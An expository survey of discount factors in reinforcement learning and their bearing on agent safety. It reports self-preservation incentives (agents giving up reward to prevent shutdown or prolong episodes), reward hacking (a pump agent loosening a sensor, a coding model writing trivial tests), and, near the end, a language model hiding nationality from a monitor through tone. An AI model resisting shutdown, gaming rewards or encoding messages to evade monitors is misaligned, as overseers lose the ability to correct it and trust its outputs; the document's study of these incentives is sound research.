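Here, an outcome is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour the outcome as oppose it.

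Suppose an agent can either enter the off state or go through a lobby to one of nine rooms, where it can stay for good. If the agent maximises average reward, only the place where it ends up matters, so it chooses whichever of the ten places has the highest reward. If all rewards are different, the off state has the highest reward in one tenth of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. In the other nine tenths, it is optimal to avoid shutdown.

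Turner and colleagues prove generally that if there are at least three places where the agent can stay forever, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. For example, a robot that can idle anywhere in a building tends not to settle in any one spot. The same applies to shutdown, but the robot can't leave that state, so it can only avoid ending up there by never entering it. In Pac-Man, thousands of other outcomes remain available as long as the ghosts don't catch the player, so most reward functions make it average-optimal to stay alive.

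#### How the result depends on γ

The agent in the lobby example is better off shutting down if the off state's reward exceeds

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{lobby reward} + \gamma\times\text{best room's reward}.$$

With γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward of the next state, so it compares the off state with the lobby alone and prefers the off state half of the time. As γ approaches 1, it prefers the off state only if that state has a higher reward than any of the nine rooms.

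If the rewards are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lobby's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.9. Shutting down is then optimal with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ. If the agent has to cross 20 squares instead of a single lobby to reach the rooms, the probability is 0.5 − 0.4γ²⁰.

| γ | One square before the rooms | Twenty squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
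| 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 17% |
| Approaching 1 | 10% | 10% |

An impatient agent is less likely to avoid shutdown, but only if the benefits of staying on are far away compared with its horizon. Even a completely short-sighted agent avoids shutdown half the time.

Turner and colleagues prove some results for every γ, but these require one action to make available an exact relabelled copy of everything that another action offers, plus more, and few environments meet this condition. Their broader result about shutdown covers only average reward. They conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and leave the connection between average reward and γ close to 1 to later work. Blackwell's theorem provides part of that connection. In a finite problem, a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 also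 has the highest average reward. So if every average-optimal policy for a given reward function avoids shutdown, sufficiently patient agents with that reward function avoid it too, though how patient they have to be depends on the rewards.

#### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that we can learn much about real systems from this counting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) first distinguishes avoiding shutdown from seeking power over humanity. Most people want to stay alive and be paid, but very few would rob a bank for money or try to rule the world. Turner and colleagues' proofs don't show that an agent that avoids shutdown would also seek power over humanity. In those proofs, "power" means the ability to achieve many different goals, which an agent might want in order to save whales.

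Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave, perhaps counting a different number of sheep in each. If Dreamland has 90 states and the agent could otherwise stay in one of nine rooms, 90 of the 99 places to settle are in Dreamland. By the same counting, most reward functions now favour going there. Either designers have a very easy way to make agents harmless, or a capable agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but then nobody can predict what an agent will do from the number of states.

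His last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on a shuffled version of them. Upbringing makes a person far more likely to value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 than the other way round, and training may do the same for an artificial agent.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises an argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that tries to account for training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in the states it met during training. For a new situation, they take a reward function that favours shutdown and swap the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the swapped version favours staying on. The swap only affects states that the agent never saw in training, so both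 versions are equally likely. When many states can be swapped with the off state, agents that favour shutdown become rare.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Training shapes behaviour in new states because agents learn features that old and new states share. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one.

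The critique succeeds against the claim that most trained agents will resist shutdown because most reward functions favour resisting it. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers try to choose good rewards and that some shuffles are more likely than others. But Thorstad's comparisons with people depend on training giving an agent reasonably good values, which also has to be shown. The theorem is still useful as a warning to designers that an agent won't accept shutdown by default. Designers have to check what the actual rewards imply, including the reward for being off.

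### What a patient agent would pay

For an agent with known rewards, it is possible to calculate how much it would sacrifice to stay on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied this question in 2024 for agents with a shutdown button. Such an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. As Thorstad sets out, Thornley's first theorem rests on six assumptions:

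- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it likes equally doesn't matter to it.
- It plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

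Under these assumptions, an agent tries to get the button pressed if it prefers what will happen then, and tries to prevent the press if it prefers what will happen otherwise.

Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more reward to influence the button. Suppose the pump agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, earning 1 unit an hour while it runs and nothing once it is off. There is a 50% chance that the operator presses the button at the end of this hour, and the agent can lower this to 10% by giving up some reward now. If nobody presses the button this hour, nobody ever will. Running on is then worth γ/(1−γ), which is higher for more patient agents, and the agent will give up as much as 0.4 times that amount.

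| γ | Value of running on | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 39.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 399.6 |

If each hour of running had a reward of −1, the agent would pay up to the same amounts to lower the chance that the button stays unpressed from 50% to 10%. Patience raises the stakes whichever way the agent leans. (This calculation assumes that running is always better than being off, or always worse. If running paid well at first and badly later, a more patient agent might pay less to stay on.)

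A steep discount makes the agent unwilling to give up much reward to prevent the button press, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to the press. With γ = 0.5, the agent still prevents it if doing so requires giving up no reward.

#### When a request changes the agent's mind

Thorstad objects that Thornley's agent hasn't been told why it should stop. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent that cares about harm should take a shutdown request into account, because the request is evidence that carrying on may do harm.

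This reply works only if the agent's rewards count the harm, and patience can weaken it. Suppose a request leads the pump agent to believe that carrying on has a 2% chance of causing an accident in the next hour, with a one-off loss of 10,000 units of reward. The expected loss is about 200 units, while the benefit of carrying on is 99 units with γ = 0.99 and 999 with γ = 0.999. The agent therefore prefers to stop at the lower γ but to carry on at the higher one. Patience doesn't make this difference if the harm lasts as long as the benefit. If an accident would reduce reward by 100 units in every later hour, the expected loss is 2 units an hour against a benefit of 1, so the agent should stop at any γ.

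### Steep discounts and single-episode goals

These calculations suggest that giving agents short horizons could make them safer. An agent that gives little weight to future reward has little to gain from staying on, or from any other plan whose rewards come late. The designer can shorten the horizon by using a low γ, or by dividing the run into episodes and having the agent maximise reward only within the current episode.

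A low γ still gives every future reward some weight, so a large enough reward can overcome the discount. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, but a reward of 1,000 units at that distance is still worth about 5 units now. A designer who relies on a low γ therefore also needs to limit the size of rewards. An episode that ends on a fixed date gives rewards after that date no weight, however large they are. Like any fixed lifetime, a fixed end date is also time consistent.

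Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter based a proposal for safe general intelligence on such an agent. It works with a human operator in a sealed room, and the episode ends if the operator leaves. Anything the agent might arrange in the outside world would come too late to affect the reward it maximizes. The argument depends on the room because, without it, an agent that could gain control of its reward within the episode would have a reason to do so, and a very capable agent might need little time.

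Episodes also leave the agent with an incentive to avoid shutdown until the end of each episode. In the button example, an agent with 20 hours left in its episode would give up as many as 8 units of reward to lower the chance of a switch-off, and in the last hour it would give up nothing. An operator who can wait should therefore switch the agent off between episodes. The agent must also have no control over when an episode ends. If it can prolong an episode in which it earns positive rewards, it has the same reason to do so as an agent that can prolong its run.

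A short horizon can make an agent harmless, but it also discourages useful long-term work and can make the agent careless. The pump overhaul loses 10 units and gains 0.2 an hour, so it is worthwhile only if the weights on later hours add up to more than 50. An agent with 24-hour episodes therefore never overhauls a pump. It will also strain a pump to gain 1 unit in the last hour of the day, even if doing so loses 100 units the next day.

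The trade-off is hard to avoid by adjusting the horizon. The sum of the weights on later hours determines both whether the agent does the overhaul and how much it would give up to stay on. Any agent that does the overhaul has weights that add up to more than 50, so it would also give up more than 20 units to lower the chance of a switch-off from 50% to 10%. This is true whether the weights come from a constant γ or from an episode. An agent with week-long episodes does overhauls for about the first 117 hours of each week, but at the start of the week it would give up as much as 67 units for the same reduction, more than an agent with γ = 0.99 would.

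A designer can avoid this by leaving the long-term planning to someone else. For example, an engineer could inspect the pumps at the end of each day and give the agent a reward of 15 units for every sound overhaul. The agent would then do overhauls even though it cares only about today. This bonus would give it an extra reason to stay on until the inspection, unless it also received the bonus after an early switch-off. Training an agent to be indifferent to its own running time can also weaken the link, though Thorstad argues that this too can greatly reduce performance.

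With the daily bonus, the agent considers the long-term effects of its work only as far as the engineer's inspections do. That is probably good enough for pumps, whose condition an expert can judge in an hour. It is much less promising for work such as a long research project, where nobody can tell at the end of the day whether the day's work was worth doing. The agent also has a reason to make a pump look overhauled when it isn't, because the episode will be over by the time the pump fails and the failure won't reduce its reward.

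## Experiments on discount functions and planning horizons

In simulations, researchers can set the risk that an agent's run will stop and measure how much reward the agent loses under each discount function. Some experiments compare hyperbolic discounting with ordinary exponential discounting, which has a fixed discount factor γ. Others use only exponential discounting and test whether an agent evaluated with one γ should plan with a lower one.

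### Building a hyperbola from exponentials

Most learning algorithms need a constant discount factor γ because they calculate each action's value from the value of the next state. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 0.05, the first step of delay reduces the remaining weight by 4.8%, and the hundredth reduces it by 0.8%.

Fedus and colleagues found a way around this in 2019. Sozou's hyperbola is an average of exponential curves, so the hyperbolic value of a policy is the same average of its exponential values. Rewriting Sozou's prior in terms of $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$ gives

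$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa t} = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma, \qquad w(\gamma) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\gamma^{1/\kappa - 1}.$$

The hyperbolic value of an action *a* in state *s* is then

$$Q_{\text{hyp}}(s,a) = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,Q_\gamma(s,a)\,d\gamma \;\approx\; \sum_i (\gamma_{i+1}-\gamma_i)\,w(\gamma_i)\,Q_{\gamma_i}(s,a).$$

The agent uses a standard algorithm to learn a separate value for each of a small set of discount factors, then adds up the values with these weights. A single neural network can learn all the values, because each extra discount factor needs only a small additional output.

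For example, an engineer could divide the prior with κ = 0.05 into four equally probable parts and take the median discount factor of each. These are about 0.901, 0.952, 0.977 and 0.993, and each gets a weight of one quarter.

| Delay in steps | Average of the four exponentials | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The approximation is close to the hyperbola up to about 100 steps and then drops below it, because only the largest γ still contributes at long delays. An advantage of this faster decay is that the approximation's weights have a finite sum, unlike the hyperbola's.

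The formula assumes that all the values belong to the same policy. Standard Q-learning, which Fedus and colleagues build on, estimates the value of acting optimally for a given γ. In a task with several decisions, the values for γ = 0.901 and γ = 0.993 may therefore be based on different later behaviour, and their weighted sum may not be the value of any policy the agent could follow.

### Pathworld

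Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a simulated environment where the agent's only decision is which of several paths to follow to the end. Path *i* is *i*² steps long and gives a reward of *i* at the end. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a hazard from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, and the agent may die at any step before it reaches the reward. Training involves no deaths, so the discount has to account for a risk that the agent has not experienced.

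The expected reward on path *i* is *i*/(1 + 0.05*i*²). The table compares this with the value an agent with γ = 0.975 would assign.

| Path | Length | Reward | Expected reward | Value with γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 144 | 12 | 1.46 | 0.31 |

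The single γ overvalues the middle paths and greatly undervalues the long ones. Fedus and colleagues measured each agent's mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the agent's value for a path and the expected reward, averaged over all paths. The error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic estimate and 0.566 for the best single γ.

Accurate values benefit an agent only if they improve its choices. In Pathworld, the agent with γ = 0.975 chooses path 4, and no other path is better. The next table adds the path an agent would choose under each discount function.

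| Discount | Mean squared error | Path chosen | Expected reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, κ = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 | 4 or 5 | 2.22 |
| Hyperbola, κ = 0.1 | 0.493 | 3 | 2.07 |
| γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 |
| Hyperbola, κ = 0.025 | 0.814 | 6 | 2.14 |
| Hyperbola, κ = 0.2 | 1.281 | 2 | 1.67 |

Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's prior is somewhat wrong. Their results support this only when the alternative is a poorly chosen γ. Except for the best one, the single discount factors they tried had errors between 1.461 and 2.809. But two of the three hyperbolas with the wrong κ had larger errors than the best single γ, and all three would choose a worse path.

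The advantage also nearly disappeared when the environment drew its hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The hyperbola's error was then 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975 and 4.029 for γ = 0.99.

The better argument for hyperbolic discounting is that no single γ suits every set of options. If only paths 2 and 9 were open, the agent should take path 9, but γ = 0.975 gives path 2 a much higher value. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the hazard is uncertain and the agent has to choose between small early rewards and large late ones. Pathworld was designed with both features, so its results show that the method works under the conditions the method was made for.

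### What caused the gains on Atari

The second test used Atari 2600 video games, a standard benchmark. Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, and trained the original and modified versions three times on each of 19 randomly chosen games. The hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow on 14 of them.

They then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The ablated agent still learned values for many discount factors but chose its actions with a single fixed γ. It performed nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, with no significant difference. Most of the gain on Atari therefore came from learning about several horizons at once. Predicting both near and distant rewards probably forces the network to represent more of what is happening in the game, which can help even if the agent never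 uses most of the predictions.

This result did not surprise Fedus and colleagues, because these games lack the kind of hazard that would make hyperbolic discounting useful. The main source of randomness in their setup was that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

Learning several horizons did not reliably improve every agent. Added to an older agent called C51, it helped in 9 of 10 games. But it worked badly with prioritised replay, which makes the agent train more often on past experiences it predicted poorly, and made results worse in 4 of 10 games. To rank the experiences, the program averaged the prediction errors across all the discount factors, but early results suggested that using only the error for the largest discount factor was better.

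### An agent that keeps putting off the reward

The Atari agent gives its discount factors the same weights at every step, so its hyperbolic discounting starts over each time it acts. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* criticised the method in 2022 for leaving out elapsed time. This problem can't appear in Pathworld, where the agent makes only one decision.

An earlier simulation showed how harmful a restart can be. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) extended AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for general learning agents, to support any discount function. The agent had an exact model of its environment, so differences in its behaviour came from the discount function and the planner, which samples possible futures.

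At every step, the agent could take 4 units immediately or move towards a reward of 1,000 units. Reaching the large reward took six steps in a row, and the first five gave no reward. Over 200 steps, always pursuing the large reward earned 33,000 units and always taking the small one earned 792.

With a constant γ, agents took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and the large one from 0.6, and showed no clear preference at 0.5. None of them departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounts with κ from 1 to 3, restarting the discounting at every step. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once and then set off for the large one. It therefore never set off, and ended with 792 units.

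The procrastination is a genuine effect of restarting a hyperbola, but the reported value of κ is doubtful. Setting off now is better than taking 4 units first and then setting off if

$$\frac{1000}{1+5\kappa} > 24,$$

which holds for κ below about 8. An agent that planned perfectly with the printed formula would therefore go straight for the large reward at κ = 1.8 and would procrastinate only at much higher values. Lamont and colleagues also report that agents took the small reward at lower values of κ and the large one at higher values, although a higher κ should make an agent less patient. The program may have used κ differently from the paper.

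Another experiment used a discount close to those Hutter proposed, with a weight of $t^{-1.01}$ on the reward at age *t*. The agent's planning horizon grew as it aged. It took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, then alternated between the small and large rewards, and finally pursued only the large one. It never departed from its plan, but it earned 15,412 units, less than half of what it could have earned, because its horizon was short at first.

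### A version that takes account of age

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, correct the method of Fedus and colleagues by changing the weights as the episode goes on. If discount factor $\gamma_i$ starts with weight $w_i$, its weight at step *t* is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j^t}.$$

This is the same calculation as updating on survival. If each $\gamma_i$ is a possible chance of surviving a step, $w_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\gamma_i$ is the true chance, given that the agent is still running at step *t*. In the example with four discount factors, the weights change as follows.

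| γ | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.901 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.952 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.977 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.993 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

By step 100, the agent acts almost as if it had a constant γ of 0.993. The agent also needs the step number, so Moghimi and colleagues feed it into the network along with the game image. Their algorithm uses the same next action for all the value estimates, which removes the mismatch between policies that separate Q-learning can cause.

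Agents were trained three times on each of 50 Atari games, with ten discount factors and κ = 0.05. The table compares the time-consistent agent with four others.

| Compared with | Games won out of 50 | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola restarted at every step | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the step number as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten discount factors, acting on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |
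| A single γ of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of time consistency, because both agents knew the step number and differed only in their weights. Its median improvement of 8% is less than half that in the first row, which suggests that much of the first row's gain came from knowing the time. With three training runs per game, the 8% improvement is evidence for changing the weights, but not strong evidence.

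It is also unclear why the change helped. Nothing in these games kills the agent at an unknown constant rate, and the reported results add up rewards without a discount. With the restarted hyperbola, a reward 20 steps away always has half the weight of an immediate one, whereas with the updated weights this distance grows from about 20 steps at the start to about 120 by step 100. The time-consistent agent's objective therefore moves closer to the undiscounted total it is judged by, which alone might explain why it did better. The agent that acted on its largest γ was far-sighted from the start and still did worse, but it didn't receive the step number. Testing an agent with both a large constant γ and the step number would help to separate the explanations.

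The scores also have limits. Moghimi and colleagues, who say they weren't trying to set records, trained for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million and left out several especially hard games. They also report clipped rewards, which count large and small gains alike, rather than the points a human player would see.

#### A test with money

In another experiment, Moghimi and colleagues trained agents to invest 100 units of wealth and decide when to spend it. Halfway through the run, the agent could buy one goal for 100 units, and at the end it could buy another, worth twice as much, for 150. In runs of 30 periods, agents that valued all periods equally bought the early goal 23% of the time, compared with 28% for agents with γ = 0.99 and 44% for agents with a hyperbolic discount (κ = 0.05). The average undiscounted benefit was 1,702, 1,670 and 1,612 respectively.

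Moghimi and colleagues take this as evidence that exponential discounting can't capture the hyperbolic agent's preferences. But only two periods give a reward, so the agent's choices depend only on the ratio of their weights. The hyperbola gives period 30 about 70% of the weight of period 15, while γ = 0.99 gives it 86%. A constant γ of about 0.976 would also give 70% and should lead to the same choices. The experiment therefore compares a steep discount with a shallow one and provides little evidence about the effect of their shapes.

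#### The risk of stopping in these tests

Any risk of stopping in these experiments is artificial. In Pathworld, the researchers chose the formula for the hazard, and the agent's prior in the main test is that same formula. The AIXIjs simulation and the investment problem include no unexpected shutdowns. These experiments don't show that the recorded running times of real agents follow a hyperbola, or that a hyperbolic agent earns more reward under those running times.

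Pathworld's agent also can't change its hazard rate, though it can spend less time at risk by choosing a shorter path. The results therefore don't show how a hyperbolic discount would affect an agent that can influence when it is switched off. As a possible next step, Fedus and colleagues suggest discounts that depend on the state and action, as in Pitis's axioms.

### Planning with a lower γ than the true one

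The remaining experiments use the discount factor as a learning aid. The designer knows which γ the agent will be judged by, but lets it plan with a lower one because the agent knows little about the environment.

Suppose overhauling a certain pump adds 0.05 units an hour, at a cost of 10. With γ = 0.99, the benefit is worth about 5 units, so the overhaul is a mistake. If a few noisy readings lead the agent to estimate 0.15 units an hour, the estimated benefit is almost 15, and the agent goes ahead. With γ = 0.9, the same estimate gives a benefit of only 1.35, so the agent correctly rejects the overhaul. A small hourly error adds up to a larger one over a long horizon. But with the short horizon, the agent would also reject the original overhaul, which adds 0.2 units an hour.

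Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2015. In their setting, an agent has observed the result of each action in each state *n* times. It estimates the transition probabilities from these samples and computes the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. Let γ be the discount factor it is judged by and $\gamma_p$ the one it plans with. As Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the result, the agent loses at most

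$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

compared with the best policy, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at $\gamma_p$ for some set of transition probabilities.

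The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals the largest reward times the difference between the two sums of weights, 1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−$\gamma_p$), so it is zero when the agent plans with the true γ. The second term is the loss from planning with wrong estimates. It shrinks as the agent collects more data and grows quickly with the planning horizon.

The trade-off is easier to see if *H* stands for 1/(1−γ), *h* for 1/(1−$\gamma_p$), and *c* for the square root. With rewards of at most 1, the bound becomes

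$$H - h + 2c\,h^2.$$

If *c* hardly changes with *h*, the bound is lowest at *h* = 1/(4*c*). Since *c* is proportional to 1/√*n*, the best planning horizon about doubles with four times as much data.

#### How useful the bound is

The bound explains the effect better than it predicts its size. For example, in a problem with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99, the agent can collect up to 100 units of reward. With 100,000 samples of every action in every state, and a bound that holds at least 95% of the time, the best planning horizon under the bound is about 36 steps ($\gamma_p$ ≈ 0.97). At that horizon, the bound guarantees only that the agent loses no more than about 82 of the 100 units.

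Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for problems of this size and report that an intermediate $\gamma_p$ minimises it only if *n* is between about 50,000 and 900,000. The upper figure roughly agrees with the formula. The lower one seems far too high, since the bound given by the formula is already lowest at a horizon of about four steps when *n* = 1,000, although that bound is a loss of 98 units and so guarantees almost nothing.

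Their experiments show a much clearer effect with far less data. They generated random problems with ten states and two actions, and let an agent act at random for 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps. Five runs give only two or three observations of each action in each state. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size. As in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, the agents lost least when they planned with a $\gamma_p$ between the extremes, and the best $\gamma_p$ rose as they got more data.

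A low discount factor works here by limiting the policies the planner can choose. At $\gamma_p$ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the transition probabilities can't affect the choice and just one policy can be optimal. At 0.99, Arumugam and colleagues estimate that about 20 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal. With fewer candidates, the planner is less likely to choose one that looks good only because of errors in its estimates.

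Other limits on the planner work too. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 and made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. The results closely resembled those for a lower discount factor. A moderate amount of randomness did best, and less was needed as data accumulated. This weakens the case for a low γ, because a designer can protect the agent from poor estimates while still having it value the distant future.

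#### When a short horizon costs little

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call existing bounds on the loss from planning with a short horizon loose because they ignore the structure of the problem. Their own bound depends on how much an agent's actions can change the next state and how much the best attainable value differs between states. If either quantity is zero, planning with a short horizon loses nothing.

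A program that recommends films might be close to this case if today's recommendation has no effect on which users arrive tomorrow. It can then maximise the immediate reward with γ = 0. The pump agent is far from this case because an overhaul changes the pump's condition for months. Lefebvre and Durand prove that their bound is tighter than Jiang and colleagues' when the error from the estimated model is small enough. Their bound depends on the true environment, which a learning agent doesn't know, so they offer it as a guide to setting γ rather than a formula.

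They also argue that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state. Most practical systems are like this, including a pump agent whose sensors miss some kinds of wear. Their result supports testing lower values of γ in such systems, though the right value depends on how late the important rewards arrive.

### Discounting as regularisation

In machine learning, regularisation means restricting or penalising a model so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) argues that lowering the discount factor γ has this effect even when the agent never builds an explicit model of its environment. Using a lower γ is equivalent to keeping the original one and adding a penalty to the learning rule.

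A common rule moves the estimated value of a state towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value *V*(*s′*) of the next state *s′*. With the lower factor, the target is

$$r + \gamma_p V(s') = r + \gamma V(s') - (\gamma - \gamma_p)\,V(s').$$

The last term shrinks every estimate towards zero, most strongly when the next state's estimate is large. If the agent estimates the next state at 50 units, using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 lowers the target by 4.5. Large estimates are often large partly by chance, so shrinking them can reduce the overall error. But this also shrinks estimates that are correctly large, which is another form of the same bias as before.

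In Amit and colleagues' experiments, how much this helped depended on the amount of data, how it was spread over the states and how quickly the environment mixed. A γ that works well with one dataset may therefore work poorly with another, even if the task is the same.

### Raising γ as the agent learns

If the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data, a designer can start with a low discount factor γ and raise it during training. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to an agent that faces a series of similar tasks. The agent uses what it learned about earlier tasks as a starting estimate for the next one, so it needs fewer new samples before it can plan far ahead. In a random problem with ten states, a good starting estimate both reduced the agent's losses and raised the best planning γ. *POMRL* also proposes rules that increase γ slowly as the agent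 gains experience.

Learning can also become unstable when γ is very close to 1. The agent's targets then depend almost entirely on its own estimates of later states, so errors in those estimates keep feeding back into the next round of learning. Fedus and colleagues limited their largest discount factor to a value known to be stable, which made their hyperbola less accurate. They cite François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst, who proposed in 2015 to address such instability by changing γ during training.

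In 2018, OpenAI used a schedule of this kind to train OpenAI Five, a group of five neural networks that played the team video game Dota 2, raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. The program made about 7.5 decisions a second, so the half-life of a reward grew from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Dota 2 matches often last more than half an hour, and a long horizon lets the agent give up an immediate gain for a later advantage. OpenAI changed and tuned many other things as well, so the system's success doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

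In some tasks, the choice of γ makes little difference. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested planning agents with γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1, and reported that performance was robust across all four. In most of their tasks, the agent gives up some reward to observe a hidden state, then makes one final decision. In one such task, Tiger, the penalty for a wrong decision is ten times the reward for a right one.

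This result fits the earlier ones. If the agent makes three observations before it decides, γ = 0.9 reduces the weight of the final outcome by 27%, which rarely matters when a wrong decision is penalized so heavily. Cooper and Velasquez's agents also know the rules of each task in advance, so they don't need a short horizon to protect them from bad estimates. The pump agent, by contrast, has to learn how its pumps wear and wait at least 50 hours for an overhaul to produce a net gain.

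## Training agents to ignore later rewards or their own running time

A lower γ can limit the effect of an agent's bad estimates. A short horizon can also make an agent safer, but then the agent has no reason to do long-term work such as overhauling a pump. A group at Google DeepMind tries to avoid this problem by having an overseer judge the long-term value of each action. Thornley and several co-authors instead let later rewards influence the agent but train it to be indifferent to how long it runs.

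### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. People may not recognise such a plan, so they can't be relied on to penalise it.

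Ordinary multi-step training favours the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where the later rewards depend on what actually happens after the action. MONA favours the action with the highest

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In effect, the designer sets γ to 0 and replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's forecast.

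Suppose the pump agent can loosen a pressure sensor, which reduces its reward by 1 unit now and inflates it by 2 units in every later hour. With γ = 0.99, ordinary training values the trick at −1 + 2 × 99 = 197 units. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no point in loosening a sensor gives no approval, so the action is worth −1 even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick. If the same overseer correctly forecasts that an overhaul will bring in 19.8 units, the overhaul is worth −10 + 19.8 = 9.8, so the agent does it.

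Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current state, its immediate reward and the approval it receives, but not any later state or reward. It may therefore try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### Three tests of MONA

In two of the three test environments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model, and each episode had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward from the second step influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

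In the coding environment, the agent read a description of a programming problem, wrote test cases, and then wrote a program. It received one reward for correct test cases and another for the share of them that its program passed. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which a bad program could pass. The ordinarily trained agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement.

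In the other language-model environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to pass on the information through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English applicant with the same finances as having "very little disposable income". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score didn't change, and was about as high as an agent could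 get without using nationality.

The experiment is good evidence that multi-step training can produce a hidden code, but poor evidence that a monitor's penalties cause one. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

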